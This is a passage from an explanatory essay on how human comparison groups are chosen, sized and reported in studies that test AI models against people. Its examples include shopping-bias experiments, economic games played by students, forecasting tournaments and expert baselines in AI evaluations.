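Cherep and colleagues write that the models' biases "exceed human susceptibility across all measured dimensions". Their results for individual models are more mixed. In the table, an effect of 10 means the feature made a product 10 percentage points more likely to be chosen. For the product seen first, the table shows the size of the effect but not its direction.

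| Feature of the product | People | Median of the 17 models | Range | Models with a larger effect than people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher rating | 5.0 | 48.8 | 2.9 to 81.2 | 16 |
| Lower price | 9.4 | 24.2 | −0.9 to 34.3 | 14 |
| Nudge | 9.9 | 8.8 | −4.0 to 37.2 | 8 |
| Seen first | 4.0 | 10.0 | 0.3 to 88.8 | 13 |

The typical model responded to ratings about ten times as strongly as people did, and to prices between two and three times as strongly. The median model responded slightly less to nudges than people did. Eight models were more susceptible than the human group, some by a factor of three, and nine were less so.

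The nudges had much larger effects, up to 62 points for GPT-4o, when the researchers gave both products the same rating and price. But no people took part in that version. People might also have paid more attention to a message about a best seller when nothing else separated the two products.

The human estimates are imprecise. The effects of rating and price on people were not statistically significant, but people may still have responded to both. The estimated price effect on people was 9.4. If a confidence interval centred on that estimate includes zero, it must also extend to at least 18.8, and seven of the models had price effects smaller than that. The uncertainty calculation accounts for similarities between choices with the same nudge or product category, but not between choices by the same person. Only 30 people made the 1,500 human choices, so the data may provide less information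 about shoppers in general than the number of choices suggests.

Other human groups have given very different results. Cherep and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the order of two items had an effect of around 30 per cent. They warn that such figures are not directly comparable with theirs, but if 30 per cent were used as the human baseline, only two of the 17 models would show a larger order effect than people.

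It is also unclear how much of the models' behaviour was a mistake. Buying the cheaper of two equally rated products is often sensible, and "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" is a real discount. The strong response to ratings is harder to defend, because small differences in rating may mean little. One pair of headphones in the experiment, for example, had a rating of 70 per cent from just two reviews.

In the main experiment, the 30 people could draw on their own tastes, whereas the models were shopping for a customer they had no information about. Under these conditions, most of the models gave far more weight to ratings than the people did, but there was no general difference in how models and people responded to nudges. When the researchers told six of the models that the customer did not trust expert recommendations, the effect of the nudges almost disappeared.

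### Classroom players described as average humans

*A Turing Test* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) has the largest human sample in Teo's list of 15 studies, with 88,595 players who were "mostly college and high school students". Mei, Xie and colleagues had versions of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play six games about trust, risk, cooperation and sharing money. The human data came from MobLab, which also supplied the human guesses in Huang and colleagues' benchmark.

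Later descriptions of these people are broader. Stanford University's *Study finds ChatGPT's latest bot behaves like humans, only better* refers to more than 100,000 people from 50 countries. That total includes 19,719 people who took a separate personality test, and their answers don't show how people play the games. In the University of Michigan's announcement, Wadley describes ChatGPT as more altruistic and cooperative than "average humans". Data from 50 countries can reveal differences between countries, but they don't make a sample of students representative of the general population.

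The people in Huang and colleagues' benchmark were probably mostly students too, so its comparison with "human" guesses likely measures how far the models' guesses are from students' guesses.

Mei and colleagues used the test that Liang discusses, which compares how common a model's choice and a randomly drawn person's choice are among people. Averaged over eight roles in the games, GPT-4's choice was more common in 45 per cent of comparisons, less common in 31 per cent and tied in the rest. When they compared two people, each had the more common choice about 40 per cent of the time. GPT-3.5 did worse than a random person, as its choice was more common in 30 per cent of comparisons and less common in 45 per cent.

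GPT-4 did badly in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players do best together if both cooperate, but each can gain by betraying the other. GPT-4 cooperated about 92 per cent of the time and people about 45 per cent. A researcher who defined rationality as maximising one's own winnings could report that students are more rational than GPT-4. The researcher could draw the same conclusion from the dictator game, where one player divides a sum of money, because many people kept everything and neither chatbot ever did.

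The size of the difference in generosity may depend on using students as the baseline. Snowberg and Yariv found that students tend to fall at one end of the range of behaviour across groups. If they are at the selfish end in these games, older adults would be closer to GPT-4, and the model's generosity would seem less unusual.

Mei and colleagues compared two chatbots with tens of thousands of people, and they point out that the variation in a chatbot's answers is therefore more like one person's changes of mind than like differences between people. Liang notes that treating a model as one representative person may reveal typical behaviour but little about how people differ. The study by Mei and colleagues therefore supports the claim that GPT-4's choices were, on average, at least as typical of MobLab's mostly student players as another player's choices would be, but it does not show that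 GPT-4 could replace a class of them.

### Why the samples do not explain the opposite verdicts

Differences between the human participants may not explain why models look rational in some studies and biased in others, since Prolific supplied all the people in the shopping study and most of those in the trading study. In the shopping study, participants responded less to ratings and prices than most of the models did. In the trading study, participants drove prices to more than twice the true value. Chen and colleagues also used Prolific, and their participants were almost perfectly consistent when dividing a budget. These were different individuals, and the researchers may have selected them differently, but neither "rational" nor "irrational" would describe Prolific users in all three studies.

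The choice of models cannot fully explain the differences between the studies either. GPT-4o kept prices within about one unit of the true value in the market, but in the shop a nudge shifted its choices by 31 percentage points, compared with 10 for people. In Xi'an, it beat the students at two tasks and matched them at the third.

The trading prompt states several times that each share will be worth 14 at the end, and it gives the interest rate and the dividends, so a trader who relies on those numbers will price the share correctly. The shop, by contrast, has no correct price or product to calculate, and the clearest numbers on the page are the ratings. A habit of relying on the most obvious number could therefore make a model look rational in the market and biased in the shop. This is only a guess, but models behaved similarly in the herding experiment, where they usually calculated a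 value from their own signal and ignored the other traders.

The two tests also reward different behaviour. Henning and colleagues give the best score to a model that trades at exactly 14. The same model would probably do badly in Mei and colleagues' test, because more than three-quarters of the prices in the human markets were 19 or higher.

To find out how much a sample matters, researchers have to give the same task to different groups of people. Among these studies, only Weitzel and colleagues did so, and how much the sample mattered depended on the version of the task.

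## Why the groups differ, and how to choose and report one

Two groups usually differ in several ways at once, even when researchers give them the same task. A conference audience knows more theory than first-year students, but its members are also older and chose to attend a meeting about decisions. The experiments that changed mainly one thing give the best evidence of why the groups' results differ.

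| Possible cause | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gained by playing | Full feedback instead of none in the two-player guessing game | 74% chose zero in round 10, compared with 25% |
| Thinking time | Barcelona students had a week at home instead of five minutes in class | 36% at level 3, compared with 9%, but fewer at or near zero |
| Incentives | Some Chinese students earned five times the standard rate | More strategic play at first, no difference by the end |
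| Realism | Instructions mentioned firms and contracts | Managers played more strategically, students hardly changed |
| Beliefs about opponents | Students played the centipede game against chess players | Games ended immediately about ten times as often |

Self-selection is missing from the table because researchers can't assign people to volunteer, but it can still matter a great deal. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, in August 2026. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches. The human entrants had chosen to compete, so they are not a sample of people in general or even of good forecasters.

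Language models often have a setting for how long they reason, which is the equivalent of thinking time for people. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard and a higher setting in a 2026 tournament, and that all eight scored better at the higher setting. A study that compares a model at its highest setting with people who had five minutes should therefore report both the setting and the time limit.

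Beliefs can change people's choices even when the beliefs are wrong. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes report that people chose lower numbers against two language models than against other people. Both models guessed 50. The participants had overestimated the models, but this did not hurt their chances of winning. With three players and a fraction of two-thirds, any number below 50 beats two guesses of 50. Even zero wins, since the target is then 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50.

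### What players already know about the game

Prior knowledge is probably the most serious problem in comparisons between students and language models. Grosskopf and Nagel's first-year students had never seen the guessing game, but many people at a conference on decision-making have. A language model's training data covers a large part of the internet, so it very likely includes the game's rules, its solution and the results of earlier experiments.

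The chess players guessed much as students did, which showed that general skill at strategy is no substitute for this knowledge. ChessBase's *6000 chess players took part in our beauty contest* suggests that this is because strong players rely on stored patterns specific to chess.

Evidence that models have memorised test questions comes mostly from outside economics. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) examines MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. The researchers hid part of a question or its answers and asked six models to fill the gap. The researchers flagged an average of 72.5 per cent of the questions as memorised. That figure may be too high, because a partial match could count and a model can sometimes fill the gap using knowledge of the subject. But most of the models also became less accurate when the researchers reworded the questions.

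*lmgame-Bench* (2025) found a similar link in *Ace Attorney*, a courtroom video game. Models that could reproduce more of the game's script tended to play it better. To reduce this advantage, the researchers replaced the names of characters and objects with neutral labels and paraphrased the plot.

A model trained on descriptions of an experiment may do more than repeat the published results. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) summarises 2023 work in which Horton translated classic economic experiments into other languages and changed their details, such as replacing snow shovels with artisan bread. The models' behaviour stayed consistent, which Horton took as evidence that they had learned something general about people.

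In the guessing game, it is hard to predict whether prior knowledge would raise or lower a model's answer. A model that draws on the theory might answer zero, while one that draws on past experiments might answer about 20, because winning numbers are often near that. GPT-4o's guess against the conference audience fell in the television version, which would make sense if the textbook wording had led it to draw on past results, though other explanations are possible.

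A better test would change the solution as well as the story. As an illustration, suppose the target is two-thirds of the average plus 20. If everyone chooses the same number x, they hit the target only when

x = (2/3)x + 20,

which gives x = 60. With two players, 60 is also the weakly dominant choice. If the average is below 60, the target lies above it and the higher number wins. If the average is above 60, the lower number wins. A player who chooses 60 therefore beats any other number, while a player who remembers that the answer is zero loses to any other number.

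This version would distinguish memory from reasoning in both people and models. If a model chose zero in both the original game and the new one, that would show only that it knew the old answer.

### Whether a conference audience is the fairer match

The best argument for using a conference audience is that its members, like the model, may have read about the game. A model that beats first-year students who have never seen the game may have won only because its training data included the textbook. The students' progress with full feedback supports this argument by showing that their first attempts are a poor estimate of what they can learn to do.

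A conference audience doesn't match a model's knowledge very closely. Nobody knows how many people in the audience had seen the game before, and 63 per cent of the audience missed the dominant choice. No person has read as much as a large language model. Researchers who switch from students to a conference audience also change age, education and occupation, so they can't tell how much of the difference comes from prior knowledge.

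Whether prior knowledge is a problem depends on the claim. It is a problem if researchers want to know how well a model reasons about an unfamiliar game. If they want to know whether the model gives better answers than the people who would use it, prior knowledge is a legitimate advantage, like a doctor's training. In that case, novices are the right baseline if they will be the users, and a conference audience would be too strict.

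For a claim about reasoning, researchers could get a cleaner comparison by recruiting only students and randomly choosing half of them to read a page about the game first. The two halves would differ in little except that page. Comparing the model with both would show whether it beats people who have had the same explanation, and the difference between the halves would show how much the explanation helps. A conference audience is still a useful additional group, particularly when the claim is about experts.

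### From a claim to a comparison group

The choice of baseline group should start with a precise claim. "Chooses the dominant number more often than adults who have never played this game" is testable because it specifies a behaviour, a standard and a population, whereas "more rational than people" is too vague. The precise claim also rules out some convenient groups, such as game theorists.

The next step is to recruit people from that population, or from the closest group the budget allows. If an AI system will advise small investors, first-year students are at best a rough substitute. Researchers who can recruit only students can narrow the claim to students, or test a smaller group of investors to see how much the two groups differ.

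People and models should get the same instructions, including the same story, examples and description of the opponents. If the model can see a record of earlier rounds, people should be able to take notes. Incentives are harder to match because money gives people a reason to concentrate, while a prize mentioned in a prompt may not affect a model the same way. Researchers can at least mention the same prize to both, pay people enough to make careless answers costly, and report the model's reasoning setting.

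At least two human groups should do the same items. One should come from the population the claim is about, and the other should differ from it in whatever seems most likely to change the result, such as experience. If the model does better than both groups, the choice between them does not affect the conclusion. If it scores between them, the report should say that it did better than one and worse than the other, because an average of the two would hide this.

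Adding a new version of the task for the model alone undermines the comparison with humans. This happened in *TasteVal*, the test of how well AI systems design experiments. Its main measure, the compute multiplier, is the computing time the best human expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needed. On four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 1.12, slightly ahead of the experts. When the researchers withheld the scoring method from the model, the multiplier fell to 0.54. The experts had worked with the scoring method and might also have slowed down without it, so the researchers treat 0.54 as a lower bound. With only four tasks, the fall was not statistically significant.

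### Forecasting tournaments as a model

Forecasting offers some of the best examples of this approach. Questions about the future largely solve the problem of prior knowledge, because nobody can have memorised next month's inflation figure. Tests on past events are less safe. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes one in which an AI system slightly outscored the median forecast of expert forecasters, but the system's developers found that 1.65 per cent of its search results had leaked later information.

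In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) put the same 200 questions to members of the public, language models and superforecasters, who are people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The 500 members of the public were recruited through Prolific and Facebook advertisements, and each answered 20 of the questions. Each of the 39 superforecasters also answered 20 and could choose to answer more.

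The researchers used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). A forecast of 70 per cent for an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The table shows results for questions generated from data series, such as share prices, and for questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites.

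| Forecaster, 2024 | Data questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median forecast | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public, median forecast | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the markets' forecasts | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without them | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

The best model did about as well as the public and much worse than the experts. If the researchers had used only one of these groups, they would have reported either that AI matched people or that it was clearly worse. The type of question also mattered, since Claude did better than the public on data questions and worse on market questions.

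Even this design did not isolate the effect of expertise. The public had an hour for 20 questions, or about three minutes each. The superforecasters had nine days, and halfway through they could read each other's forecasts and discuss them. Some of their lead over the public may come from the extra time and discussion.

AI forecasting has improved greatly since then. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, was ahead of the superforecasters on market questions.

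But the people and the AI systems were no longer answering the same questions. The superforecasters' predictions date from 2024, and the institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. To compare the 2024 predictions with newer AI forecasts, it adjusts scores for the difficulty of each question, so the scores can change while the predictions stay the same. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the superforecasters' market score was 80.3 in April, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. *The copier line* gives a published figure of 75.6 from August data, based on only 57 resolved market questions.

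Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the result, but some of its criticisms are easy to check. It points out that AI developers now know what kinds of data questions to expect, whereas the superforecasters were seeing them for the first time. It also says that some models copy the market forecasts in their prompts. GPT-4.5 gave the exact market value for 26 of 122 questions. Market forecasts are themselves human judgements, so comparing copied ones with the superforecasters' forecasts compares two groups of people. Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters did not work in teams, but it overlooks the discussion stage that Karger and colleagues describe.

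Metaculus keeps its comparison more direct by recruiting forecasters for each tournament. Ten "Pros", whom it selects for their past accuracy, answer some of the same questions as the AI bots, and the bots can't see their forecasts. Metaculus combines the Pros' forecasts and those of ten leading bots into two team forecasts, usually by taking the median. For a yes-or-no question, the score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability),

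where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. A negative score means that the Pros did better. The latest results, from 1 December 2026, are in Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
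| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the Pros had given 70 per cent to an outcome that occurred, a score of −20 would mean the bots had given it about 57 per cent, and a score of −0.26 would mean they had given it 69.8 per cent. The Pros' lead in the summer was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935).

The conditions still differed in the spring tournament, where the Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots had only the last hour and a half. The bots may have benefited from later news, and the Pros from each other's ideas. The Metaculus comparison also has no group from the general public. Combining ForecastBench's two human groups with Metaculus's practice of collecting new human forecasts each season would make a better design than either has alone.

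### Reweighting two groups to describe a third

Results from two groups can provide a rough baseline for a population that contains both kinds of people. As an illustration, suppose that 80 per cent of the people an AI system would advise are novices and 20 per cent are experienced players. If the novices behave like Grosskopf and Nagel's students in the two-player guessing game and the experienced players like the conference audience, the share who choose zero is

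0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 37% = 15.4%.

A model that chose zero 20 per cent of the time would beat this baseline and the students alone, but lose to the conference audience alone. It would also lose to the mixed baseline if experienced players made up more than about 37 per cent of the population, because 10 + 0.37 × 27 is roughly 20. Stating this threshold is more helpful than defending one exact mixture, since readers can judge whether their own population is above or below it.

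The calculation requires the actual mix of people, and it assumes that experience is the only difference that matters. Experienced players in the general population may know much less than people at a conference, in which case 15.4 per cent is too high. The two original samples also give the estimate a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way.

Reweighting works better in the two-player game, where the right choice doesn't depend on the opponent, than in the 18-player game. In the larger game, novices who expected some experts among the players might guess lower than they would against other novices. Reweighting their average from an all-student session would then give the wrong estimate, and researchers would have to run a mixed session instead.

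### How many people to test

A baseline also needs enough people to detect a difference that matters. Researchers should choose that difference before they collect the data. They usually plan for 80 per cent power, an 80 per cent chance of finding the difference if it exists, and test at the 5 per cent significance level. For two separate groups of equal size, each needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² / (difference)².

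The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. As an illustration, detecting a difference of 5 points between average guesses, when individual guesses have a standard deviation of 20, takes

2 × 7.84 × 400 / 25 ≈ 251 people in each group.

Detecting a difference half as large, 2.5 points, would take about 1,000 people per group. With only 32 per group, the number of professionals in the herding study, a test would reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more.

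If researchers can run a model thousands of times, they can estimate its average for a given prompt almost exactly. Only the human average is then uncertain, and about 125 people would be enough for the 5-point difference. More model runs can't reduce that number further. Researchers also need more people when participants influence each other, as they do in a market.

Giving both sides the same questions can reduce the number of observations needed, since hard questions lower both scores. The spring forecasting tournament had 99 shared questions, and the bot team's average of −1.25 had a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. This implies a standard deviation of about 18 for the differences on individual questions. A tournament of that size could reliably detect a gap of about 5 points, but detecting a gap of 1.25 would take about 1,650 questions, or nearly 17 such tournaments.

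A result that is not statistically significant therefore doesn't show that bots and Pros are equally good. The interval is more informative. In the spring, the data were compatible with anything from a Pro lead of almost 5 points to a bot lead of more than 2, but not with a gap as large as the 20 points seen a year earlier.

### Mean, median or best attempt

After testing a group, researchers must choose which figure represents it. The mean is the expected score of a randomly chosen member, so it suits a claim about replacing one person with a machine. The median describes a typical member and is less sensitive to a few extreme results. The best attempt shows what at least one person in the sample could achieve, so it suits a claim that AI has surpassed experts.

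"Median" can refer to the median forecast or to the typical forecaster. ForecastBench scores the median forecast for each question, which usually does better than the typical forecaster because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose three people give an event a probability of 90, 60 and 30 per cent, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, an average of 0.22, but the median forecast of 60 per cent scores 0.16.

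A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* objected that comparing a single model's forecast with the median of a group is unfair. The objection holds if the alternative to the model is a single expert, but not if it is a panel of experts. Metaculus compares bots with Pros both as teams and as individuals, and the results differ. In the spring, the two teams were almost level, but nine of the ten Pros individually outscored every bot. By the summer, four of the ten did. The Pros could read each other's forecasts, so their individual scores partly reflect the group's judgement.

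*TasteVal* uses the best attempt as its baseline and had 24 experts for eight tasks, an average of three per task. Such a baseline tends to rise with the number of people who try. If experts' scores on a task follow a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, the best of two will average about 66, the best of three 68, and the best of ten 75. A researcher could therefore make the baseline harder to beat by recruiting more people of the same ability, so a study that uses the best attempt must report the number of attempts.

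Taking the best result also rewards luck. Metaculus avoids this by ranking bots for its team on questions that the Pros did not answer. *TasteVal* uses the same score to choose the best expert and to set the baseline, which makes the baseline somewhat harder to beat. Model scores are not raised in this way, because the main measure averages each model's six runs per task.

Claude Opus 5.5 beat this strict baseline in October 2026, using computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts to reach the same results (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its lead over the average expert would presumably have been larger. Claude Fable 5.1 was an estimated 1.68 times as efficient as the best experts, but its interval ran from 0.76 to 3.81, so it could have been less efficient than they were.

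The result would also look different with equal spending. An average human attempt cost $9,123, including salary, and an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282. For the price of one human attempt, a company could run the model about 32 times and keep the best result. But comparing the best of 32 model runs with the best of three people would mostly measure cost-effectiveness, and it would exaggerate how good a typical run is.

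### What to report

Wei and colleagues reviewed research on measurement and on AI evaluation, and recommended how to design, carry out and report human baselines. They turned these recommendations into a checklist, used it to review 115 published baselines, and concluded that existing baselines cannot reliably support claims of "superhuman" performance. This is partly because some reports leave out how researchers produced the baseline, so readers can't judge whether it was rigorous.

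*HumanVQA* (2026), a later audit of 101 tests for models that interpret images, found that only 49 had a human baseline. Of these, 47 gave a numerical score, but just one gave the time people had to answer, and a different one gave the resolution of their screens. Readers of the others can't tell whether people had ten seconds or ten minutes to answer.

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the standard for AI companies' reports, asks for the number of participants, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them. It also asks which resources participants could use and how their test differed from the AI system's. If the human figure is neither the mean nor the measure used for the model, the report should briefly explain the choice. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) treats documentation as a separate stage, after design, implementation and execution.

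A useful description of the student baseline for the two-player guessing game would fit into two sentences: "We recruited 132 first-year students with no training in game theory, who played for about $0.64 a round, and 13 of them (10 per cent, with a margin of error of about 5 points) chose zero in the first round. A conference audience of 130 chose zero 37 per cent of the time, with a margin of about 8 points." Readers could not recover any of these details from a report that combined the two groups and said only that "humans" chose zero 23 per cent of the time.

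Publishing each person's answers would be better still. Other researchers could then reweight the groups, use the median instead of the mean, or count dominant choices instead of averaging guesses. They could also calculate the standard deviation, which had to be assumed in the recomputed test of the language models' guesses.

### Testing people and AI together

All these recommendations assume that comparing an AI system with unaided people is worthwhile. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, object that such comparisons dominate AI research and encourage developers to replace people. They want researchers to measure how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than without one. A model that scores well alone may be a poor partner if it never asks questions or hides its uncertainty. They cite Bansal and colleagues, who found that making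 a model more accurate can make a person and the model perform worse together, because people find it harder to predict when the model will be wrong.

This is a strong objection to some uses of human baselines. If a bank plans to give its traders an AI adviser, a test in which the adviser trades alone can't show whether the traders will follow its good advice and reject the bad. Since *TasteVal*'s experts had no AI advice on their experiments, its results don't show how well an expert and Opus 5.5 would do together.

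But some AI systems act alone. If a bank lets a model trade without supervision, or an economist replaces survey participants with a model, there is no team to test. Kulveit and colleagues accept this, and would keep tests of AI alone as a cheap first stage, reserving studies with real participants mainly for systems close to release. They object that researchers often treat the first stage as the only one that matters.

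Testing human-AI teams also requires a human baseline. Kulveit and colleagues sketch a trial in which software developers fix real bugs under three conditions: working alone, working alongside an AI system, or handing work over to it and returning later. In a fourth condition, the AI works alone. The benefit of the AI is the difference in performance between developers who have it and those who do not. This will depend on who the developers are, since a beginner may gain more from help than an expert, or may fail to notice when the help is wrong.

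In such trials, groups can also differ in how well they work with AI. Kulveit and colleagues consider this a particularly important confounder and suggest measuring it first. Students who use chatbots every day could gain more from an AI adviser than experienced managers do, even if the managers make better decisions on their own.
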